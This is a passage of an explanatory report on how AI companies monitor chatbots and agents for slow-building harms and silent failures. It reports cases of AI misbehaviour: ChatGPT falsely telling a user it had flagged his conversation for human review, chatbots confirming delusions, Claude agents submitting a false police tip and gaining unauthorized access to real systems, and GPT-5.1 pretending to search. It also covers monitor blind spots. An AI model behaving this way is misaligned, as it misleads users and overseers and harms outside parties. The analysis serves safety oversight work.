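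Brooks also complained to OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, describing the harm and including excerpts. According to Adler, the replies were mostly generic, with advice on changing the chatbot's personality settings, and nobody passed the case to the safety team. ChatGPT told Brooks that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and marked the conversation for human review, but it had no ability to do either. A less persistent user might have believed it and not complained.

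OpenAI said that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

This case shows that a conversation can go badly wrong for weeks even when the company has a suitable classifier and the user complains. It can't show how often that happens, because Adler chose the conversation knowing it had ended badly.

It also can't show how well the classifiers would work as an alarm. Suppose they marked most of ChatGPT's answers to Brooks as too agreeable. They might also mark most of its answers to a novelist who wants encouragement after every chapter. To find out, someone would have to run the same classifiers on a random sample of equally long conversations and see how many looked like Brooks's. Studying more cases of harm wouldn't provide that comparison. A research team whose summary appears on a Stanford website analyzed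 the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, and found that chatbots were often highly sycophantic. But without logs from people who came to no harm, a reader can't tell whether chatbots were any more sycophantic with the 19.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of distress. The table adds Platformer's calculation of how many people each estimate would represent if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

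| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also counts suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added together. The numbers also depend on the unit. Possible psychosis or mania looks seven times as common when OpenAI counts users instead of messages.

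To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and looked for the signs in real conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that OpenAI analyzed a statistical sample. OpenAI warns that the figures may "change materially" as its methods improve. It also says its system has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

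As with the monitors in the previous section, detection errors can greatly change such estimates. If 0.07% is the share of users the system flagged, and its precision is 25% and its recall 80%, the true share is about 0.02%, or 175,000 people. If its precision is 80% and its recall 25%, the true share is about 0.22%, or 1.8 million people. OpenAI didn't publish the system's precision or recall, or say whether it had already corrected for these errors. Georgetown Law criticizes the company for not describing its method in detail and not committing to regular updates.

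A weekly share also doesn't show how long each person's problem lasts. If the same 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the share over a year would still be 0.07%, but if different users did each week, it would be about 3.6%. In the first case, fewer people would be affected, but for much longer. A company concerned about harm that builds up would want to know which case is closer to the truth.

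OpenAI reported large improvements as well. In recent traffic, answers that fell short of its standards for these conversations had become 65% to 80% less common since the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians who compared the updated model's answers with GPT-4o's found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones. But the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and two people choosing at random between "desirable" and "undesirable" would agree about half the time. These figures measure improvement in the chatbot's answers and don't show that fewer users were in distress.

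Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that Adler had warned that companies tend to publish analyses that reflect well on them. OpenAI's headline figure was the improvement, but the company also disclosed, less flatteringly, that more than a million people a week may be discussing suicide plans with its product. It added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models.

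### Monitoring across conversations

Detecting harm that builds up slowly requires some memory of what came before. In September 2025, OpenAI was testing a system that switched sensitive conversations to a more careful model. Turley wrote, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), that it switched "on a per-message basis". The system could still have considered earlier messages when deciding whether to switch. A month later, Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose team had tested GPT-5, praised its advice but told the Times that it couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

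OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) deals with risk that appears only across separate conversations. For example, someone might hint at violent intentions on Monday and on Thursday ask a question that is worrying only in light of those hints. A specially trained model now writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about the earlier conversation. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern.

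In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm in long single conversations, and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, the improvements with GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or say whether these are relative increases or percentage points. A 50% improvement on a rate of 40% could mean a new rate of 60% if it is relative, or 90% if it is in percentage points. The tests used difficult invented conversations, so they don't show how often the summaries help real users.

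The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The man who stopped his tablets mentioned none of these, and neither would many people with delusions like Brooks's. Privacy is one reason to keep the scope narrow, because a company that looks for every harm that builds up slowly has to keep notes on all its users' private lives.

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) propose a less intrusive method in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*. They look only at the chatbot's answers and count eight kinds of risky behavior, such as the chatbot claiming to have emotions, presenting itself as better than human relationships, or promising always to agree with the user. One such answer may mean nothing, but a company can add them up over a conversation or over months. A classifier that needs little compute selects suspicious answers, and a language model checks them. On held-out test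 answers, the method had an average precision of 86% and recall of 76%. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, the classifier cut the number of calls to the language model by 97.1%.

In a set of conversations related to delusions, the risky behaviors clustered together and persisted from one answer to the next far more than chance would explain, which supports adding them up. But Akpinar and colleagues had people check only the flagged answers in the real conversations, so they couldn't estimate recall there.

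They also chose the eight behaviors partly because a reader can recognize each from a single answer. This brings back some of the original problem, because a chatbot could show none of the eight while congratulating a man, week after week, on stopping his medication.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of these slower harms in real use. It covers 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. They and their colleagues examined whether a conversation could leave someone disempowered, meaning that the person's beliefs about reality become less accurate, or that their value judgments or actions stop reflecting their own values.

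To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The table gives the rates of severe potential for harm and of signs that harm had occurred.

| What the model looked for | Example | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
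| Severe potential to distort beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | The user relies on the chatbot for moral judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Signs of distorted beliefs | The user adopts a conspiracy theory and acts on it | 0.048% |
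| Signs of distorted actions | The user sends a message the chatbot wrote and regrets it | 0.018% |

A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day in the first row. The rate of moderate or severe potential varied widely by subject. It was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. If more programmers joined, the overall rate would fall even if the rate in conversations about relationships stayed the same.

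Chatbots usually distorted beliefs by agreeing with something the user already believed, and rarely by making something up. Most of these conversations escalated as users built on each confirmation and returned for another. In some, the chatbot answered claims of persecution with "CONFIRMED" over dozens of exchanges.

The automated ratings are approximate. The screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations in a test, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but rating every severe case as moderate would also count as within one level. Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time, so the last two rows would not include a user who regretted something and never returned to say so.

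They also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with regret. Ratings therefore reveal some harm, but mainly when the user has noticed it.

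This comparison doesn't prove that people prefer disempowering answers. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who want reassurance may give a thumbs up more readily. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model of the kind that developers use in training. When they used it to choose among as many as 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts, the share of disempowering answers changed little. At least in that test, the reward model didn't strongly reinforce users' apparent preference for such answers, but using it didn't make them much rarer either.

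Among the same rated conversations, potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before that increase, but users may also have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

### What would show that a chatbot caused harm

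None of these figures shows that a chatbot made anyone ill. People with suicidal thoughts would talk to ChatGPT even if it had no effect on them, just as they talk to friends and search the web. In 2024, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide, according to a survey cited by Platformer. Mania may also keep someone up all night writing to a chatbot. In the logs, this would look much the same as a chatbot keeping a healthy person awake until they became manic.

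Researchers quoted in Columbia Magazine see no reason to think that chatbot use alone can cause psychosis. They suspect that the reported cases involve people who were already close to serious mental illness. Even if they are right, a chatbot could still do a great deal of harm by triggering the illness or keeping someone from getting help.

In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more.

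Tests with simulated users avoid this problem by giving every chatbot the same user. Researchers in New York and London simulated a user with symptoms of psychosis and found that Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model were more careful, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. This is good evidence about how the chatbots behave, but it can't show what happens to a real person.

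The strongest design would be a randomized trial, like the one that showed the heart drugs were dangerous. A company would assign consenting users to a more agreeable or less agreeable version of its chatbot, follow them for months, and measure outcomes outside the chat logs, such as sleep, relationships and hospital admissions. It would have to keep following people who stopped using the chatbot, since they may be the ones who got better or worse.

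It would be wrong for a company to give people a version it believes is dangerous. But when it has a safer version ready, it could release that version to randomly chosen users a few months before everyone else and compare the two groups. Companies already assign users at random in A/B tests, so they would mainly need to get consent, run the tests for longer and measure harm better.

A trial would need very large groups to detect effects on rare outcomes. More than a million people worldwide develop schizophrenia or a related disorder each year, or roughly 1 in 8,000. If an agreeable chatbot raised that risk by half, a year-long trial would need about 630,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Only a few companies have enough users for such a trial, and they would also need access to medical records.

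Much smaller studies can detect effects on more common outcomes. The Stanford experiment needed only about 1,000 people to find an effect on their willingness to make up after an argument. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomized trials of sustained chatbot use. Neither found a lasting benefit to users' psychological health or well-being, although one reported that people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice.

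## Failures that look like normal operation

A chatbot can slowly draw someone into a delusion while its toxicity score, refusal rate and user ratings all look fine. This is a silent failure, one in which every signal in use stays in its normal range. A chatbot can also fail silently by giving a false answer that looks right, treating groups of people differently, or getting worse because of a faulty server. An AI agent can do something on another organization's website that nobody notices for months.

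### Defining a silent failure

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, defines silence with a test called the detectability predicate, written δ (delta). It depends on the state of the system and on the monitors that the company has installed:

δ = 1 if at least one monitor gives a reading outside its normal range

δ = 0 if every monitor gives a reading inside its normal range

A failure is silent when δ = 0, so the same failure can be silent at one company and obvious at another that has better monitors. A silent failure stays undiscovered until the company adds a monitor, somebody reads the outputs, or the harm shows up somewhere else, such as in court.

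The result also depends on how wide the company makes the normal ranges. Almost every failure is silent if the ranges are very wide, but narrowing them causes more false alarms. Suppose a company has 20 independent monitors, and each has a 1% chance of leaving its normal range on an ordinary day. At least one will do so on about 18% of days (1 − 0.99²⁰), or about 66 days a year.

Bajaj calls a company's blindness to a failure incidental if a suitable monitor exists but the company hasn't installed it, and structural if no available signal could distinguish the failure from normal operation. The man who stopped taking his tablets could be an example of either. In the original story, he discussed stopping with the chatbot for weeks, so a monitor that read whole conversations might have caught the problem. If he had never mentioned it, nothing in the logs would have distinguished him from a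 healthy user. The company can fix incidental blindness with software, but to fix structural blindness it needs a new source of information, such as a follow-up survey.

Whether blindness is structural or incidental depends on what monitoring counts as available. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a bug in TRL, an open-source library for training language models. The bug corrupted the training calculations while the usual charts of training progress looked healthy. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification. That comparison was possible all along, so someone who counts code review as monitoring would call the blindness incidental. Bajaj considers most of the drift, integration and evaluation failures in the paper's dataset incidental, which is fairly encouraging, since known methods could have caught them.

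### How many known incidents were silent

Bajaj collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company postmortems and the press, and classified 19 (53%) as silent.

| Class of failure | Example | Incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | An invented legal citation | 13 | 8 |
| Integration | Answers based on out-of-date documents | 10 | 4 |
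| Evaluation | A test that no longer reflects real use | 5 | 5 |
| Model drift | A model's behavior changes without notice | 4 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | Servers run out of memory | 4 | 0 |

Bajaj uses the evaluation failure class for faults in the monitoring itself, so the five incidents in it are silent by definition. Of the remaining 31 incidents, 14 (45%) were silent.

A bigger problem is that a failure rarely reaches a court or a newspaper if the company catches and fixes it within an hour. Suppose companies have 1,000 failures, 100 of them silent. If 1% of the 900 detected failures and 10% of the silent ones become public, the public record will contain 9 detected failures and 10 silent ones. Silent failures would then make up 53% of the record but only 10% of all failures. The record also leaves out silent failures that nobody has discovered yet, which creates a bias in the other direction,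 and nobody knows which bias is larger.

The labels are uncertain too. Whether δ is 0 depends on which monitors a company had installed, and a court document may not mention them. In practice, Bajaj labeled an incident silent if people discovered it only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks to months later. If that were true of 19 of the 36 incidents, the median time to discovery would also be weeks, but Bajaj reports a median of 72 hours.

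Bajaj labeled every incident alone. Mukund Pandey then sorted 20 of them into classes and agreed with Bajaj on all 20. But Pandey received only the definitions of the classes, so this check didn't test Bajaj's judgments about which incidents were silent. Bajaj also cites Pandey's research as support and discloses the connection. In another check, Bajaj added 14 composite incidents built from anonymized patterns at companies, and the silent share barely changed, at 52%. This adds little evidence, because Bajaj both built and labeled the composites.

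One real incident, a terrible case of silent failure, involved ordinary accounting software rather than AI in the usual sense. The British Post Office's Horizon system, which dates from 1999, produced false shortfalls, and the Post Office treated them as fact. More than 700 people who ran local branches were wrongly prosecuted.

The collection shows that silent failures can do serious harm and that they occur in several parts of an AI system. The 53% figure shouldn't be used as an estimate of how often failures are silent.

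### Steady accuracy and shrinking variety

Bajaj cites a striking result from Pandey's research, in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 for five weeks while the variety of its outputs fell 6.5-fold. Bajaj calls this empirical data, but it comes from a simulation. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, generated 100 outputs for each week and held accuracy steady on purpose. The diversity score is the number of different categories divided by the number of outputs, so it fell from 20 ÷ 100 to 3 ÷ 100. (That is closer to 6.7-fold.)

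| Week | Categories | Accuracy | Diversity | Entropy, as published | Entropy, out of 20 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.200 | 0.965 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.200 | 0.979 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.080 | 0.900 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.080 | 0.973 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.030 | 0.867 | 0.32 |

Entropy measures how evenly the outputs are spread over the categories, with 1 meaning perfectly even. Pandey recommends it as an early warning. In week 4, when 12 of the 20 categories had disappeared, the published entropy was slightly higher than in week 1. The published figures match a calculation that includes only the categories still in use, so they mostly show how evenly the outputs were spread over those categories. The last column repeats the calculation with all 20 categories and shows the loss clearly. A company could install a monitor for this failure and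 still miss it if the formula leaves out the unused categories.

The simulation shows how a failure of this kind could stay hidden, but not that this happens in practice. Pandey also describes a deployed recommendation system that began showing people very repetitive content. Its accuracy looked healthy and people clicked as often as before, but they browsed less deeply and stopped scrolling sooner. Confirming the cause took one to two weeks because nobody was monitoring variety. Pandey doesn't publish data from this system.

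### False answers that look right

In 2023, a New York lawyer submitted a brief that cited six court cases invented by ChatGPT. An invented citation has the same format as a real one, with plausible names and dates. It contains no rudeness or refusal, and the lawyer was presumably satisfied with it. Air Canada's customer service chatbot made a similar error when it told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline had no such policy, and a Canadian tribunal held it liable.

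A simple check would have revealed either error. Software can look up each citation in a legal database or compare a chatbot's promises with the airline's written policy. In Bajaj's terms, the blindness was incidental. But a lookup only confirms that a case exists. A lawyer would have to read the case to notice that the chatbot had described it wrongly. If a company measured false answers by counting invented citations, the count could fall to zero while misdescribed cases became more common.

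Many answers can't be checked against a database. One substitute is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) warns that a model's answers can drift away from reality and still agree with each other. Kinne founded a company with a method for detecting this kind of drift, and so has a commercial interest in the claim. The essay's evidence is also indirect. It cites a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorization. This shows that devices can pass review and soon fail, but a recall also means that somebody noticed the problem. The basic logic is still sound, because a chatbot that gives the same wrong dose every time will pass a consistency check.

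False answers are harder to find when a system works in several steps. Pandey describes a system that looked up a client, fetched the client's profile and applied risk rules to it. The first step sometimes picked a different client with nearly the same details. Every later step then worked correctly on the wrong person's profile and passed its own checks, and the error took several days to find. In a simulated version, the first step had a confidence of 0.31 and the next four averaged 0.875. The average over all five was 0.76, which looks acceptable, although the whole result depended on an identification that was probably wrong. A monitor that recorded the lowest confidence instead of the average would have caught the simulated error.

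Bajaj proposes a "failure budget" for each use of AI. Credit decisions and legal filings may have at most 1 failure per 1,000 requests, customer service 5, and internal search 20, with severe failures counting extra. Setting a limit in advance is a good idea because it forces a company to decide how much error it can tolerate. But the formula counts only the failures the company observes, so silent failures don't use up any of the budget. A law firm that couldn't check citations would always appear to be within its limit.

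To show that it was within the limit, the firm would have to check a random sample of answers. By the rule of three, it would need to find no failures in about 3,000 of them to be reasonably confident that its failure rate was below 1 in 1,000.

### Unequal treatment

A careful reader could recognize a false answer, but discrimination may not be visible in any single case. If a company's software rejects a job applicant, the rejection may look reasonable, since most applicants are rejected and nearly every application has some weakness. The evidence is in the pattern of decisions across many applicants.

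Overall accuracy is a poor way to find a failure that affects a small group. Suppose software makes the right decision for 87% of applicants, and then its accuracy falls to 60% for a group that makes up 3% of them. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 percentage points, to 86.2%, which is within the normal range in Pandey's simulation.

A company could compare outcomes directly. If the software advances 30% of applicants from group A to an interview and 24% from group B, the 6-point difference could easily be chance in a small sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size at the usual standard of statistical significance, the company needs about 860 applicants from each group. It also needs to know who belongs to which group, which many companies avoid recording. Any difference it finds may also be due to different qualifications in the two groups.

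Paired tests get around most of this. The company sends the software two copies of the same application that differ only in, say, the applicant's name. With invented results for 1,000 pairs:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both copies advance | 220 |
| Neither advances | 680 |
| Only the copy with a group A name advances | 80 |
| Only the copy with a group B name advances | 20 |

The rates are again 30% and 24%. But if names made no difference, the 100 pairs with different results should split about evenly, and a split of 80 to 20 would almost never happen by chance. Qualifications can't explain the gap either, because they are identical within each pair. About 220 pairs would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, compared with 860 real applicants from each group. However, the test covers only the difference the company thought to vary. Software that ignores names may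 still respond to dialect, a home address or a gap in employment.

Pandey reports a real problem found with this method, although it involved computer systems rather than groups of people. A service decided whether users could access certain resources. The same request sometimes got one decision when it came through the website and another when it came from a different program, because the two formatted it differently. Each channel looked acceptable by itself. Engineers found the inconsistency only by sending matched requests through both.

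A system's explanations of its decisions can be wrong even when the decisions are right. Pandey describes a risk-scoring system whose automatic explanations repeatedly cited geography when the real cause was people's behavior. In a simulation of the same fault, removing geography changed the prediction by less than 4%, while removing the speed of a customer's transactions changed it by 45%. An auditor who relied on the explanations would have suspected the system of discriminating by neighborhood. Explanations could also cite behavior when the system was really using geography. Changing one input and watching the decision gives better evidence than reading the explanations, though reading them may seem easier.

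### A month of worse answers

In August 2025, people began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. These complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual ones, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the problem first looked like normal variation. By late August the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and Anthropic investigated. It found three separate bugs in the systems that run its models.

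The first bug, introduced on August 5, sent some requests to the wrong kind of server. The second put odd characters or broken code in some answers. The third interfered with how the model chose its next words, so it picked worse ones too often. Anthropic corrected the first bug's routing on September 4, but FAUN.dev lists the last fix, for customers who use Claude through Amazon, as September 18. Anthropic had already marked the incident resolved on September 17 in its public notice, *Model output quality* (2025).

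Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains why the company took so long to detect three bugs that made Claude's answers worse. Its evaluations didn't pick up the decline that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which kept engineers from seeing the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. Each bug caused different symptoms on different kinds of hardware, so the complaints didn't point to one cause.

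The bugs also affected only some requests, so they were hard to see in averages. The routing bug peaked on August 31, when it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in one hour, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. To illustrate with invented error rates, if 5% of normal answers and 15% of affected ones were poor, 6.6% of all answers in that hour would be poor. If the bug affected only 1% of requests, the figure would be 5.1%.

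A company would have to grade about 750,000 answers from before the bug and as many from after to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 5% to 5.1%. If it compared affected servers with unaffected ones, it would need only about 140 answers from each group. But it would have to know which servers to compare, and it could sort its answers by hardware, model, conversation length, country and many other things. If it tried 50 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, it would expect two or three false alarms even if nothing was wrong. Sending the same test prompts to every kind of server each day would be simpler and wouldn't require reading private conversations. The prompts would have to be difficult enough that the model couldn't recover from its mistakes.

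Users noticed this incident before the company's measurements showed it, as they had with ChatGPT's flattery four months earlier. The company had the complaints but couldn't connect them to a cause.

Businesses that build on someone else's model see even less. Bajaj describes how developers noticed in March 2023 that GPT-4 was following instructions differently and writing code in another style, although OpenAI had announced no update. They discovered the change about a week after it began, by comparing their experiences on forums.

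Sometimes the fault lies in a tool that the AI system depends on. In another of Pandey's cases, a service that supplied user profiles began to time out. The system logged no errors. It filled the gaps with old or default values and approved some requests that it should have refused. In Pandey's simulation, the share of incomplete profiles rises from 4% to 58%, while accuracy falls only from 0.87 to 0.84. Incomplete profiles would be very easy to count, so a company should want to track them. Easy-to-collect signals aren't always the problem, and in this case the company had chosen the wrong one.

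### Actions outside the chat window

AI agents can fail without saying anything wrong to a user. At about 11:30 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test with no user, in which the model visited random web pages, made up example tasks and carried them out. The model wrote that it might have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as noting that the page contained no description of the killer.

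A monitor that scored the text would have found nothing wrong with this message, which is polite and sounds helpful. It would be admirable from a real witness, and it is harmful only because the model had witnessed nothing. The model also did not obviously break its instructions, which prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms.

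Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police on October 7, and the public learned of it two days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They had a record of the tip, but the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam filter kept detectives from wasting time on a false lead, but it also removed the best chance that someone outside Anthropic would notice.

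By Bajaj's definition, this was incidental blindness, because the evidence was in the logs from the first night. Software can easily list every form an agent submits. The list might be long, and most of the forms harmless, but someone could start with those on police and government websites.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on someone else's server or reached data that was meant to require payment. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude models also filed visa forms during tests. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the tip, though partly because of the spam filter. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations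 until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behavior.

More serious incidents earlier in the year also took a long time to find. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to other organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but the tests were connected to the internet by mistake. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, which it announced on July 30.

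The search had missed some transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it about seven months later, in August, only because it was gathering material to show METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. The first search is a clear case of the streetlight effect, though an understandable one, since Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had good reason to start with the transcripts most likely to contain incidents.

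Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, but four known cases are too few to show reliably what share of such incidents the search catches. A search that catches only 47% of them would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, which may have made them easier to find.

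The police tip was already in Anthropic's logs when it published that result on September 9. The wider search may have missed the tip because a search for break-ins isn't designed to find a politely worded false statement on a web form. It also may not have covered that test, or may have excluded the tip as too minor, since Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe.

Anthropic had a record of what the models did in its own tests and could go back to it months later. It may have no such record when a customer's agent fills in a form, and the organization receiving it may have no reason to suspect that an AI system sent it.

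## Finding problems that nobody defined in advance

Most monitors, like Anthropic's search for break-ins, can find only harms that someone has already named. A few methods start without a list of harms. A company can sort its conversations by subject and look for surprises or, before releasing a new model, run it on old conversations. People outside the company can collect evidence that its logs don't contain.

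### Sorting conversations into groups

The best-documented system for sorting conversations is Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, it works in five steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and summarizes what the user wanted, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software converts each summary into an embedding and groups summaries with similar meanings.
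3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and description. Another model removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information.
5. Clio arranges the groups under broader headings, and analysts explore them on a map. They can color the map by, for example, how fast each group is growing.

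Step 2 groups the summaries with an algorithm called k-means. It starts with a chosen number of center points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, and moves each center to the middle of its summaries. It then repeats the assigning and moving until the groups stop changing. Every summary ends up in a group, even one that resembles no other summary.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, nearly all of it for the summaries. Reading the same conversations at two minutes each would take people about 3,300 hours.

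Clio can reveal abuse that no single conversation shows. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was acceptable by itself, but the accounts belonged to an automated spam network, which Anthropic banned. Clio also revealed people reselling access to Claude. However, all the abuse that Tamkin and colleagues describe in detail broke rules Anthropic already had. They also used Clio to look for unforeseen risks when Claude was first able to operate a computer, but they don't name any new kind of harm that it found.

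To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects. Clio matched 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a similar test with 18 harmful subjects, accuracy was lower, at 84%, partly because Claude tends to be evasive about such material.

In both tests, the researchers supplied the correct list of subjects, and Clio assigned its groups to them. The figures therefore show that Clio sorts conversations well, but they don't measure how often it would detect a subject that nobody had listed. When Clio generated its own headings, the researchers found most of them sensible. One exception was a heading about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology, under which Clio placed many questions about geopolitics.

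### From a group to a classifier

Analysts can use the groups to find faults in existing classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 500,000 conversations and had a model score how concerning each one was. They compared these scores with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged conversations in the same group. The two measures were correlated (r = 0.71), and the differences between them revealed possible classifier mistakes. For example, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

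A company can also build a classifier from a new group. Suppose an analyst finds one titled "Encourage users who have stopped taking prescribed medication". Authorized staff read some of the conversations and write a definition of the problem. They turn the definition into a question for a model, with fixed answers that include "none of these", and have people label a sample to measure the model's precision and recall. The company then runs the classifier on all its traffic, and this kind of advice appears on its dashboard for the first time.

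The company needs the classifier because the size of a group is a poor measure of prevalence. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs on the same conversations produce different groups. A group's title also tends to describe its most worrying conversations. If researchers ask what the chatbot did wrong in each conversation, the model will find a fault in every one, and may describe simple agreement as "uncritical sycophancy".

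A summary of the conversation with the man who stopped taking his tablets could read, "The user shares an update about his health and receives encouragement." This is accurate, so it would probably pass the check by Tamkin and colleagues, in which people judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. But k-means might group it with conversations about exercise and diet, and an analyst would see a group of cheerful conversations about healthy living. Asking the model whether each user had changed a medical treatment would separate his conversation from those conversations, but someone would have to think of that question.

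Rare problems can disappear even when the summaries are good. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations in which about 0.002%, or roughly five, broke the company's election rules. Anthropic could count them because it had already defined the violations. If nobody had defined the problem and the minimum group size were 50, Clio would drop a group of five or merge it with others.

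The company would need about 2.5 million conversations to expect 50 violations. Analyzing that many conversations would cost about $1,200 at the 2024 price. A bigger obstacle is that the 50 violations might be of ten different kinds, and k-means could scatter them among ordinary questions about politics. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

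### Trying a new model on old conversations

Clio examines conversations after they happen. In June 2026, OpenAI described a way to look for problems before a model is released. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next answer.

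An automated audit searches these answers for new kinds of misbehavior. For each kind they want to track, the researchers write instructions for a grading model and use its results to forecast how often the behavior will occur. After the release, they run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts. They studied four releases this way, using about 1.3 million conversations.

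Models may behave differently when they recognize a test, and this method makes tests hard to recognize. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each set of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.12% of the simulated conversations and 5.38% of the real ones.

The method can also find a problem that nobody had listed. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search, which the researchers call calculator hacking. They established only after the release that their audit would have revealed this beforehand. Calculator hacking is the only significant new misbehavior they know of in ChatGPT during the period, and it was fairly common, so it gives little evidence about whether the method can find rarer problems.

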